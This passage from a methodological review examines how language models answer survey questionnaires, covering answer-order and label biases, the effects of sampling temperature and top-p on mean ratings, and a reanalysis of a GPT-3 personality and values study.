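Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in two collections of opinion surveys, which together cover about 3,800 questions. The higher the entropy of a group's answers, the better the models seemed to represent that group. This offers another explanation for a result that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reported in 2023. The base models they tested were most aligned with people who have lower incomes, hold moderate views, or are Protestant or Catholic, and poorly aligned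 with people who are widowed or over 65. In the surveys they used, the groups with the best alignment had the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories, and the poorly aligned groups had the least evenly spread answers.

Llama 2 70B Chat and two instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were exceptions. On the American opinion questions, before the adjustment, their apparent alignment did not follow the groups' entropy. Their initial training had used the most computing power, so entropy may not explain the apparent alignment of every later model.

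### Whole forms in sequence

To test whether models do better when they can see their earlier answers, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had them fill in the whole census questionnaire one answer at a time, with a summary of the answers so far in each prompt. Most models completed 100,000 forms each, and GPT-4 completed 500. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these forms from an equal number of real ones. The classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time for every model, with or without randomised answer orders.

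A classifier that guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. If a classifier's accuracy is a, the total variation distance between the two sets of forms is at least 2a − 1, where 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. For 90 per cent accuracy, the distance is at least 0.8 (the paper gives 0.9). The two sets were very different, but a classifier can combine small differences across 25 answers, so we can't infer from its accuracy how wrong any single answer was.

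The classifier did even better, at over 99 per cent, on forms that models completed using Argyle and colleagues' election questions and interview format. GPT-3 in the original study was given a real voter's other answers, but these models started with a blank form and had only their own answers. A model may predict a real person's missing answer fairly well and still be unable to generate a realistic population.

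### Answers that follow the end of the list

The bias doesn't always favour the top of the list. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model from 2022, at a temperature of 1. One question asked the model for its political orientation on a seven-point scale.

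| Direction of the scale | Most common answer | Share of 1,030 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Strongly conservative | 99.6% |
| Strongly conservative to strongly liberal | Strongly liberal | 99.3% |

GPT-3.5 almost always chose the last answer in both orders. Averaging the results from the two orders would give a distribution split between the two extremes, with hardly any answers in between and a mean close to "moderate". Neither the distribution nor the mean describes a political view that the model expressed consistently.

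In each run, GPT-3.5 also rated how relevant various concerns are to moral judgements. These ratings barely varied with the political label it chose. The average rating for respect for authority was 3.36 among the runs that chose "liberal" and 3.34 among those that chose "conservative", compared with 1.88 for human liberals and 2.81 for human conservatives. On all three of the researchers' measures, even the "liberal" runs gave moral ratings closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals. GPT-3.5 also gave high ratings to fairness and avoiding harm, which liberals tend to emphasise, so these results don't establish that it had conservative morals.

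Park and colleagues reversed the options for nine questions on which GPT-3.5 had been almost unanimous. On six of them, at least 90 per cent of runs still gave the original answer. Two questions about the side effects of a company chairman's decision used similar seven-point scales. When the side effect was harmful, 100 per cent of runs chose "a lot of blame" in the original order and 94 per cent in the reverse order. When it was helpful, the share choosing "a lot of praise" fell from 99 to 3.5 per cent, and nearly all the other runs chose "no praise". Perhaps the order decides the answer when the content of the question gives the model only a weak preference. A researcher who tests only one order cannot tell whether this has happened, even if the answers are unanimous.

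*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The study made ten kinds of change to the questions or answers, including reversed answer order, misspellings, paraphrases and an added middle option. Each version was repeated 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

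When the list of answers was reversed, all nine models chose the originally first answer, now last, more often. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to more than twentyfold, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B. If each answer kept its number, as in the paper's example, this would be a position bias. But the paper's description of the method gives the answers new numbers, so position alone may not have caused the change.

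"Don't know" was the last option in the original list and the first in the reversed one. After the reversal, the combined share of "don't know" and unusable replies fell from 40 to 8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 19 to 2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the extra choices of the new last answer may therefore have come from replies that used to be "don't know". If a researcher discards "don't know" replies, the answer order also affects which questions have enough data to analyse.

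Rupprecht and colleagues counted a model's answers to a question as robust only if 25 repetitions gave exactly the same response distribution before and after the change. When the answer order was reversed, this was true of 69 per cent of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68 per cent for Mistral 7B, 50 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers conclude that larger models are generally more robust, although Mistral 7B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times its size. Models whose answers vary by chance also score worse on this criterion, since they would seldom produce identical counts twice even for an unchanged question. The smallest Llama models varied the most, so their poor results are partly due to chance.

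Changing a prompt in several ways at once can affect the answers more than any one of the changes alone. Gemini's answers were robust for 55 per cent of the questions after a paraphrase, but for only 24 per cent when the researchers also reversed the order of the answer options. A test that changes one part of the prompt at a time can therefore make a model look more stable than it is.

### Do the biases resemble those of people?

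People also react to the order of answers. In written surveys they tend to favour answers near the top of the list, and in spoken surveys those near the end. If models did the same, their order effects might be useful to a researcher who wants to simulate people, for example to test a questionnaire before a real survey.

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of nine models, including base and chat versions of Llama 2, with known human tendencies. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions based on American opinion polls and collected 50 answers to each version at a temperature of 1. Some of the changes between versions, such as reversing the order of the answers or adding a "don't know" option, affect people's answers, while others, such as swapping letters within words, do not. A model that behaved like people would shift its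 answers in the same direction as they do after the first kind of change and would not react to the second.

None of the nine models consistently reacted to changes in the questions as people do. When researchers reversed the order of the answers, the three base versions of Llama 2 and one instruction-tuned version showed the preference for early answers known from written surveys. Two Llama 2 chat models and one version of GPT-3.5 shifted significantly toward later answers, and the other two models showed no significant change. All nine reacted to at least some misspellings. Compared with the base models, the Llama 2 chat models reacted less to changes that affect people and more to misspellings.

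People with firm opinions are less easily influenced by the format of a question, but in the two smaller Llama 2 base models, reversing the order of the answer options changed the answers more when the model had seemed more certain. The correlations between entropy, which is lower when a model is more certain, and the size of the change were −0.50 and −0.66. This makes sense if the apparent certainty came from a strong preference for a particular letter or position, since reversing the order would then move most of the probability to another answer. In Llama 2 70B Chat, the correlation was positive (0.47), closer to the human pattern.

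A model can match human opinions without matching human biases. Tjuatja and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the distribution of Americans' answers about equally well, but the two models' answers shifted very differently when the questions changed. Rupprecht and colleagues' models preferred the last answer, but that one similarity to people isn't enough to show that a model processes a list the way a listener does.

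### The wording and length of the scale

The phrases on a scale can affect the ratings even when their order stays the same. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and gave "rather important" less probability regardless of its intended meaning. The World Values Survey uses "rather important", and replacing it with a phrase that models prefer may change the answers without any change in the attitude that the scale is meant to measure.

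Rupprecht and colleagues changed the number of answers by removing the middle option from scales that had one and adding one to scales that did not. On scales with four or five points, every model's average rating was between 0.16 and 0.53 points closer to the centre when there was a middle option. Results for longer scales were less consistent, but on eleven-point scales most models chose the middle more often than expected by chance. Two studies of the same model could therefore produce different results about how strong its opinions are just because only one of them offered a neutral answer.

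Long scales also made the answers less stable. For most models in that experiment, fewer questions gave identical results after a change when the scale had ten points instead of four. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine*, models spread probability over ten-point scales so erratically that the final study reduced the scales to positive and negative answers. This makes the results more stable but treats a rating of 6 the same as a rating of 10.

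### Evidence from 2026

Much of this evidence comes from older models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) again found large changes when researchers reversed the order of the survey options or changed the form of the reply. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) still describes dependence on order and labels as a general feature of language models' survey answers. Newer experiments suggest that the problem depends heavily on training and what the researcher calculates from the ratings.

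Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight open-weight models in base and instruction-tuned versions on 1,235 opinion questions. They tested each question with five reworded scales and six answer orders, and used four label formats. The base models were very unstable. They favoured early answers, gave different answers when the labels changed, and sometimes switched sides on an issue when only the scale had changed. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had a less favourable result for tuning, finding that it left A-bias about the same, but the two studies used different measures.

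Instruction-tuned models answered more consistently without any labels when the answer order was randomised. The researchers attribute this to conflicts in connecting each label with its answer. Removing the labels could work better than looking for neutral letters, at least for instruction-tuned models that can reply with the words of the answer.

*AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found little effect of answer order. Reversing fixed answer options raised the average score by 0.03, which was not statistically significant, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. When models answered in their own words, the correlation was lower, at 0.73. These results concern scores averaged over many items, some of them reverse-scored, so a preference for one end of the scale can partly cancel out. Answer order may therefore matter little for comparing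 models' total scores, but it remains a concern when reporting the answer to a single question.

A model can also answer consistently without matching people's answers. In Park and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 chose a kiss from a film star over 50 dollars in all 520 runs, whichever option came first. Of 3,493 people who answered the same question, 51 per cent chose the kiss.

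## What sampling temperature does to a rating

The layout, labels and order of the answers affect the scores that a model computes. The sampling temperature doesn't affect those scores, only how the software turns them into probabilities. Changing the temperature makes the ratings more or less random and, except with certain response distributions, also moves their average.

### The formula and its limits

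At temperature T, the softmax gives rating i, with score z(i), the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / [sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all ratings j]

The probabilities here cover only the tokens for ratings on the scale. The model's score for each rating is divided by the temperature T, so a low temperature magnifies the differences between scores. If the score for the rating 5 is one point higher than the score for 4, then 5 is 2.7 times as likely as 4 at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely rating approaches 1, which gives the same result as greedy decoding. As T grows, the divided scores all approach 0, and the ratings become equally likely.

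The probabilities at T = 1 are enough to calculate those at another temperature, without the scores. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities, and at T = 2 taking their square roots.

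Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40 per cent at T = 1.

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 14.5% | 22.7% | 58.2% | 4.34 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 3.85 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 14.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% | 29.8% | 3.47 | 1.33 |
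| Very high | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | 1.41 |

The spread of the ratings increases with temperature, as expected, but the mean also falls by two points. Two researchers sampling from the same scores at different temperatures could report strong agreement in one case and an almost neutral attitude in the other.

### Why the average moves

The mean rating is m = sum of r(i) × p(i), where r(i) is the number of the rating. To see how it depends on T, start with the logarithm of the probability:

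log p(i) = z(i) / T − log[sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all j]

Differentiating with respect to T gives −[z(i) − z̄] / T², where z̄ is the average score weighted by the probabilities. The probability itself therefore changes at the rate −p(i) × [z(i) − z̄] / T². Ratings with above-average scores lose probability as T rises, and the others gain it. Multiplying each rate by r(i) and adding them up gives

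dm/dT = −Cov(r, z) / T²

Cov(r, z) is the covariance between ratings and scores, which is positive when higher ratings tend to have higher scores. In the example it is 0.65 at T = 1, so raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 lowers the mean rating by about 0.06.

Changing the temperature leaves the mean rating unchanged only while ratings and scores are uncorrelated. A symmetric distribution such as 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent has a mean of 3 at every temperature. Most distributions of real ratings are not symmetric around the midpoint. For these, a higher temperature tends to move the mean towards the centre of the scale, and a lower one tends to move it towards the most likely answer.

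Reversed items don't correct this. They cancel a general preference for high numbers, but temperature moves the ratings of forward and reversed items in opposite directions, so after reverse-scoring both shift the total the same way. Suppose the distribution above applies to each of five forward items, and its mirror image to each of five reversed ones. The total score is 43.4 out of 50 at T = 0.5, 38.5 at T = 1 and 34.7 at T = 2. The respondent seems to have a less pronounced personality at higher temperatures, even though the scale is balanced.

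### Two models that change places

Temperature can also change which of two models has the higher mean, because the shift in each model's mean depends on its whole distribution of ratings. Suppose that at T = 1 the probabilities of the five ratings are 30, 5, 5, 20 and 40 per cent for model A, and 0, 0, 20, 60 and 20 per cent for model B. The zeros are probabilities too small to matter here.

| Temperature | Mean of model A | Mean of model B |
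|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 4.04 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 4.00 |

With greedy decoding, model A's rating shows stronger agreement than model B's. At T = 1, its mean rating shows weaker agreement, and the order changes at a temperature of about 0.26. Both rankings are calculated correctly. Greedy decoding uses only each model's most likely answer, so it ignores the 30 per cent probability that model A assigns to strong disagreement, while the mean at T = 1 includes it. A researcher has to decide whether "agrees" describes a model's most likely answer or its mean rating at T = 1.

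Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 differs slightly from greedy decoding. Model A still gives a rating of 1 about once in 19 draws, because at T = 1 that rating was not much less likely than a rating of 5.

### Which distributions are sensitive

The next table compares three distributions at a range of temperatures. In the peaked distribution, the rating 4 is eight points above every other rating. The nearly flat distribution gives 24 per cent to the rating 5 and 19 per cent to each of the others. The skewed distribution is the one from the first example.

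| Temperature | Peaked: mean | Nearly flat: mean | Skewed: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 4.99 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.21 | 4.34 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 3.85 |
| 1.5 | 3.98 | 3.07 | 3.61 |

The peaked distribution hardly changes because almost every draw has the same rating and score, which leaves very little covariance between them. The other ratings become common only when T is large enough to make an eight-point difference small. At T = 2 the mean is still 3.91.

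In a flat distribution all the scores are equal, so the covariance is zero and temperature has no effect. When one rating has a slight lead, the covariance is small, but the rate of change also includes a factor of 1/T², which is 100 at T = 0.1. The mean therefore barely moves above T = 1 and moves a lot near 0, where a score lead of less than 0.25 is enough to make one answer dominate. This is a strong argument against greedy decoding when a model has no clear preference, because the result looks as definite as one from a peaked distribution.

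The skewed distribution moves throughout the range, since its scores differ considerably and rise steadily with the rating.

Jang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning puts most of the probability on one answer. If so, temperature should change the ratings of tuned models less than those of base models. But the same tuned model can have a peaked distribution for one item and a skewed one for another, so testing a few items doesn't show how much temperature affects a whole questionnaire.

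### Answers off the scale and top-p

Temperature also affects the many tokens that aren't ratings. Suppose one digit scores 15 points higher than each of 100,000 other tokens. At T = 1 the other tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent, but at T = 1.5 they have 82 per cent. Real scores are less uniform, but this example shows how a moderate increase in temperature can make a model stop giving ratings. If the researcher discards the unusable replies, the remaining ratings may come disproportionately from items for which one rating scored clearly highest.

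Many programs can limit this with top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A p of 1 keeps every token and is the default for OpenAI's models, according to the *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, a third-party summary.

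Top-p can also remove valid ratings. In the first example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the ratings 2 to 5, which have 95 per cent of the probability, and discards the rating 1. This raises the mean from 3.85 to 4.00. A top-p of 0.8 also discards the rating 2 and raises the mean to 4.24. If the software applies temperature first, the ratings that top-p keeps depend on the temperature. At T = 2, the four most likely ratings have just under 90 per cent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all five. A paper that gives the temperature without the top-p value doesn't fully specify how it obtained its ratings.

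### What experiments have found

Four recent studies tested how temperature affects models' answers to survey questions. Abels and colleagues used twelve models to simulate people in ten countries. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models how strongly an American, Mexican or Chilean person would express certain emotions. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025) used Mistral 7B to predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compared simulated respondents with real ones in two surveys.

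| Study | Temperatures | Measure | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abels and colleagues | Below 1, including 0.3 | Error in a country's mean answer | Larger error at lower temperatures |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 0.2 to 2 for Mistral 7B | Ratings from 1 to 6 | Scores "largely stable" |
| Sinacola and colleagues | 0.1 to 1 | Share of individual answers predicted correctly | Less than two percentage points |
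| *Silicon Samples* | 0.1 to 1.5 | Two distances between simulated and real respondents | One stable, the other higher in three of six models |

#### Matching individuals and matching averages

Abels and colleagues found that low temperatures made predictions worse, while Sinacola and colleagues report their highest accuracy for one kind of question at T = 0.1. These results are compatible because predicting an average is a different task from predicting an individual's answer. Suppose a population's answers follow the first example exactly, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. With greedy decoding, the model answers 5 for everybody, which is correct for 40 per cent of people but makes the mean 1.15 points too high. At T = 1 the mean is correct, but a random draw matches a given person's answer only 27.5 per cent of the time. The better temperature therefore depends on whether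 the researcher wants to predict individual answers or describe the population.

Abels and colleagues gave each model short descriptions of individual people's values, based on their answers to other questions in the World Values Survey. They read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model and averaged them over many people. They calculated the effect of temperature from these probabilities, which avoided noise from randomly sampled answers. The error in the predicted national means increased as the temperature fell, whether the prompt described a person's values, their demographic background, only their country, or a typical human. A temperature of 0.3, which an earlier study had used, gave larger errors than a temperature of 1.

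Raising the temperature is not a complete solution, however. The models' answers at T = 1 were less varied than people's, and a higher temperature would spread them out but also shift the mean. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the formula:

q(i) is proportional to p(i)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(i))

They choose β to keep the mean at its original value. For example, suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 1, 4, 10, 70 and 15 per cent, with a mean of 3.94 and a standard deviation of 0.70. At T = 2 the mean drops to 3.66. A β of about 0.27 restores it to 3.94 by moving probability towards the higher ratings, and the standard deviation is then 0.96. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using all the other questions, and the corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. The correction improves only the spread, because any error in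 the original mean remains.

In Sinacola and colleagues' experiment, Mistral's accuracy on categorical questions fell from 51.14 per cent at T = 0.1 to 49.46 per cent at T = 1 with one prompt. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 66.98 per cent at the lowest temperature and 67.32 per cent at moderate ones. Categorical accuracy varied by about as much between prompt wordings, from 49.9 to 51.7 per cent. In the imaginary population above, accuracy falls by 12.5 percentage points between greedy decoding and T = 1. The much smaller change for Mistral would make sense if it put most of its probability on one answer, although accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this. Repeated runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.001 all had an accuracy of 68.26 per cent, which makes them easy to reproduce but doesn't reduce their errors.

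#### How stable the emotion ratings were

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested Mistral 7B most thoroughly, with 48 combinations of situation and emotion for each of three nationalities. They compared ratings at different temperatures using the rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rating at one temperature is higher than one at the other, minus the probability that it is lower. The next table gives the absolute value of this correlation, with results for the three nationalities combined. The researchers treat values below 0.13 as negligible.

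| Temperatures compared | Change in 1/T | Significant differences, out of 144 | Effect of at least 0.13 | Effect of at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 3.57 | 69 | 31 | 7 |
| 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.43 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.3 and 2.0 | 0.27 | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 2.0 | 4.50 | 94 | 69 | 23 |

Calling the scores stable is reasonable for temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3, but less so for the full range, where temperature had more than a negligible effect on almost half the prompts. The step from 0.2 to 0.7 changed more ratings than the larger step from 1.3 to 2.0. This fits the formula, in which the probabilities depend on 1/T. Two studies that use temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 therefore differ much more in 1/T than two that use 1.3 and 2.0. The test mainly detects whether ratings move up or down, so it could miss a distribution that spreads out evenly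 on both sides.

The researchers also raised the temperature for the other models, to 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 and to 1 for Phi 4 and Qwen 3 32B. They measured the variety of the ratings as the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. For Qwen with the American persona, this number was below 2 at the default temperature and rose by 3.4 at the higher one. For real Americans, it was 4.94. At the higher temperature, Qwen used most of the scale but reproduced fewer of the patterns in the human data. Its score for these patterns, which adds a point for each match and subtracts one for each reversal, fell from 4 to 1.

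Smaller changes in this score are hard to interpret. The OpenAI model in the study accepted only its default temperature, yet its score in the temperature comparison also fell, from 3 to 2. If the researchers reran it at the same setting, the score can change by one point even when the temperature stays the same.

Qwen and DeepSeek, the two models whose ratings clearly became more varied, can both write out their reasoning before they answer. When they do, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the rating. Different draws can lead to different arguments and then to different ratings, even if the final digit is almost certain once the argument is complete. The formula applies to each token separately, so it can't predict how the final ratings will change when a model reasons first.

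#### More variety without more realistic respondents

*Silicon Samples* treats each respondent's 100 answers as a single point. It measures how far each real person is from the nearest simulated respondent, and how far each simulated respondent is from the nearest real person. It then divides the 95th percentile of each set of distances by the same percentile for distances among real people, so another human sample would score 1.

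Between T = 0.1 and T = 1.5, the first measure changed by at most 0.033 for any model. The second rose clearly for three of the six models:

| Model, World Values Survey | Real people to nearest simulated: T = 0.1 | T = 1.5 | Simulated to nearest real person: T = 0.1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.290 | 1.257 | 0.812 | 1.087 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.270 | 1.271 | 0.939 | 1.044 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.261 | 1.285 | 0.970 | 1.076 |
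| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.277 | 1.276 | 0.708 | 0.716 |

At a low temperature, Qwen's simulated respondents stay close to typical people, and none match the less typical ones. At a high temperature, the respondents vary more, but some of the new combinations of answers are unlike any real person's, and the less typical people are hardly better represented. Drawing each answer independently from the human distribution for that question, without a language model, gave a better result on the first measure (1.161) than any model did at any temperature.

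Llama hardly changed on either measure, as we'd expect from very peaked distributions. At T = 1.5, the software could not parse 9.7 per cent of Qwen's answers to the World Values Survey, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues lost over 70 per cent of the replies from their open models at the same temperature. High temperatures can therefore make a model's answers unusable before they vary as much as those of a human sample.

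### Models with a fixed temperature

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for every model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that users of Claude Opus 4.1 could set either temperature or top-p, but not both. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists both settings as unsupported. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores these settings if a user includes them. Anthropic's interface returns an error for any value other than the default, according to a developer's summary in the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*.

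A researcher who gets an error message knows that the temperature setting is unavailable. If the service ignores the setting without an error, the researcher can request a temperature of 0, receive answers sampled at the default temperature, and report them as the result of greedy decoding.

Other companies have similar restrictions. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of at least one of its Kimi models, and sets its top-p at 0.95, according to the Kimi documentation. In the first example, that top-p would remove the rating 1, however many answers the researcher collected. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is "none". *Silicon Samples* also tested different temperatures on gpt-5.4-nano with reasoning turned off, so those results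 may not apply when the model reasons before answering.

When the probabilities of the ratings are available, a researcher can record them once and calculate the distribution at any other temperature, as Abels and colleagues did. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate the distribution at the default temperature from repeated draws. Recalculating from those draws is less reliable, especially for higher temperatures, because a rating that never appeared in the sample keeps an estimated probability of zero. The recalculation also works only if the model gives its rating without reasoning first.

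## GPT-3's values under two layouts and several temperatures

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 two psychological questionnaires to see what kind of person its answers described. They varied the layout and the temperature, and published averages for every temperature. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but these averages are detailed enough to test several explanations of the results, including the researchers' own.

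### The design

The Human Values Scale, part of the European Social Survey, has 21 short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to them to be rich." Respondents say how similar each person is to them, from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). The scale measures ten values with two items each, except for universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which has three. In the second questionnaire, HEXACO, respondents use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate 60 items about six personality traits.

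The researchers first gave GPT-3 both questionnaires in single-item prompts, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They collected 100 answers to each item at every temperature except 0, where they collected one. They then gave GPT-3 the values scale again as a partly completed questionnaire containing its own earlier answers, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They didn't repeat HEXACO in this layout.

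The paper calls the model only "DaVinci", a name OpenAI used for both a base model and later instruction-tuned versions. A footnote gives a limit of 4,000 tokens per request, which suggests an instruction-tuned version, since the base model accepted about half as many.

An answer of 1 means the greatest similarity, so the researchers subtracted each answer from 7 to make higher scores mean greater similarity. The means in the table cover all temperatures. The slope is the change in the score when the temperature rises by 1, and "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

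| Value | Mean, single items | Mean, earlier answers shown | Slope, single items | Slope, earlier answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 | −0.51 | −0.21 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 | −1.54 | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 | −0.99 | −0.07 (n.s.) |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 | −0.71 | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 | −0.91 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
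| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 | −0.28 | 0.15 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 | 0.02 (n.s.) | −0.35 |

(The paper omits the minus sign from the slopes for security, conformity and hedonism in the last column, although its own averages for these values fall as the temperature rises.)

Security is GPT-3's third most important value with single items and its second least important with earlier answers. Part of this change is a general drop in the scores, which average 5.47 in the first layout and 4.04 in the second. The scale's manual, published by the German social science institute GESIS, recommends subtracting a respondent's average over all items, because some people give high ratings to everything. GPT-3's apparent priorities still change after this correction. Security falls from 0.40 above average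 to 1.35 below, and stimulation (the desire for excitement and novelty) rises from 0.33 below to 1.21 above.

### Thirteen items with the same answer

At T = 0.1 with single items, six of the ten values had a mean score of exactly 6 and a standard deviation of zero. GPT-3 had answered "1" to all 13 items for these values in each of the 100 runs, rating itself very much like someone who wants to be rich, someone who wants every person treated equally, and someone devoted to their friends. The paper's text gives all the means as between 4 and 5, but nine of the ten in its table are above 5.

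GPT-3's answers may simply reflect a bias toward the digit 1, like the label biases found in other models. They may also reflect a bias toward the first option in the list, or toward agreeing with any item. The experiment cannot distinguish these biases, because "1" was both the first answer and the strongest agreement. None of the items is reversed, so any of these biases would raise all ten scores.

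Miotto and colleagues report that GPT-3 attached less importance to nine of the ten values as the temperature rose, but these negative slopes may have another explanation. The answer "1" is scored as 6, the maximum, so that score can only fall. If GPT-3 favoured "1" for a reason unrelated to the items, a higher temperature would shift some of that probability to other answers and lower the scores without any change in what the model "valued".

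Label bias cannot be the whole explanation. If the items' content made no difference, all items would have the same response distribution, and their scores would fall equally fast as temperature rose. But at T = 1, power had fallen to 4.57 and benevolence only to 5.82. The content probably influenced GPT-3, but a temperature of 0.1 magnifies even a modest preference for "1" so much that items with quite different distributions can all get a 1 in every run.

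GPT-3's answers to "How old are you?", a question with no rating scale, also changed with temperature. The average age was 33 at T = 0 and 25.6 at T = 1, where individual answers ranged from 13 to 75. The share of answers giving its gender as female fell from 85 per cent at T = 0.1 to 60 per cent at T = 1.

With single items, the scores at T = 0 are inconsistent with those at T = 0.1. Achievement and power both scored 5 at T = 0, but 6 in all 100 runs at T = 0.1. Universalism, self-direction and stimulation also got the same score in every run at T = 0.1 and a different one at T = 0. Temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so the answers at T = 0 should have appeared in many of the 100 runs. The two rows therefore cannot come from the same response distributions. OpenAI may have changed the model between the runs, the prompts may have differed, or the table may contain a mistake.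 Whatever the cause, the T = 0 row is unreliable evidence of GPT-3's most likely answers.

### Did earlier answers make GPT-3 more coherent?

Miotto and colleagues conclude that including earlier answers in the prompt made GPT-3's values more coherent and more like those of people. They point out that when the prompt contained only a single item, GPT-3 endorsed both tradition and new ideas, a combination they consider unlikely in one person.

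The averages are inconsistent with the simplest version of another explanation, that GPT-3 copied labels from the prompt. The second item, about being rich, is one of the two items for power. At T = 0.2 with single items, power averaged 5.93, so the item about wealth must have averaged at least 5.86, because the other item cannot exceed 6. With earlier answers, power averaged 2.92, so the item about wealth averaged at most 4.84, because the other item cannot be below 1. Its average therefore dropped by at least a point when the prompt contained only one earlier item, about creativity, and its answer. That answer was almost certainly a "1" in nearly every run, because the first prompt is identical in both layouts, and copying it would have kept the score for wealth at 6.

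The same reasoning applies to later items on the form. Over all temperatures, the item about seeking adventure must have averaged at least 4.5, and the next item, about always behaving properly, at most 3.34, so GPT-3 clearly distinguished between neighbouring items. It may have inferred what sort of person was filling in the form, or simply varied its answers, but we can't tell which from the averages.

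The evidence for coherence is mixed. The theory behind the scale groups the values into four categories, and Miotto and colleagues say that scores within a category tended to become more similar. This happened in conservation (security, conformity and tradition), where the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 1.36 to 0.57. But the gap between achievement and power, which form another category, grew from 0.28 to 0.93. The bigger change was that scores in different categories became less similar.

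#### Correlations between values

With single items, the correlations between values were low, at most 0.22. This says little about GPT-3's coherence, because answers from separate prompts are unrelated at any one temperature. Combining the temperatures creates weak correlations because most of the scores fall together. For conformity and power, we can estimate this effect by multiplying the two slopes by the variance of the temperatures and dividing by the two standard deviations:

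(0.99 × 1.54 × 0.083) / (0.79 × 0.92) = 0.17

The published correlation is also 0.17.

With earlier answers in the prompt, the correlations became much stronger. Some of them resemble the human correlations in the GESIS manual, which come from a German sample. Achievement and power correlate at 0.92 in GPT-3's answers and 0.98 in people's. Others are very different:

| Pair of values | GPT-3 with earlier answers | People in Germany |
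|---|---|---|
| Achievement and power | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Self-direction and stimulation | −0.23 | 0.70 |
| Stimulation and universalism | −0.94 | 0.28 |
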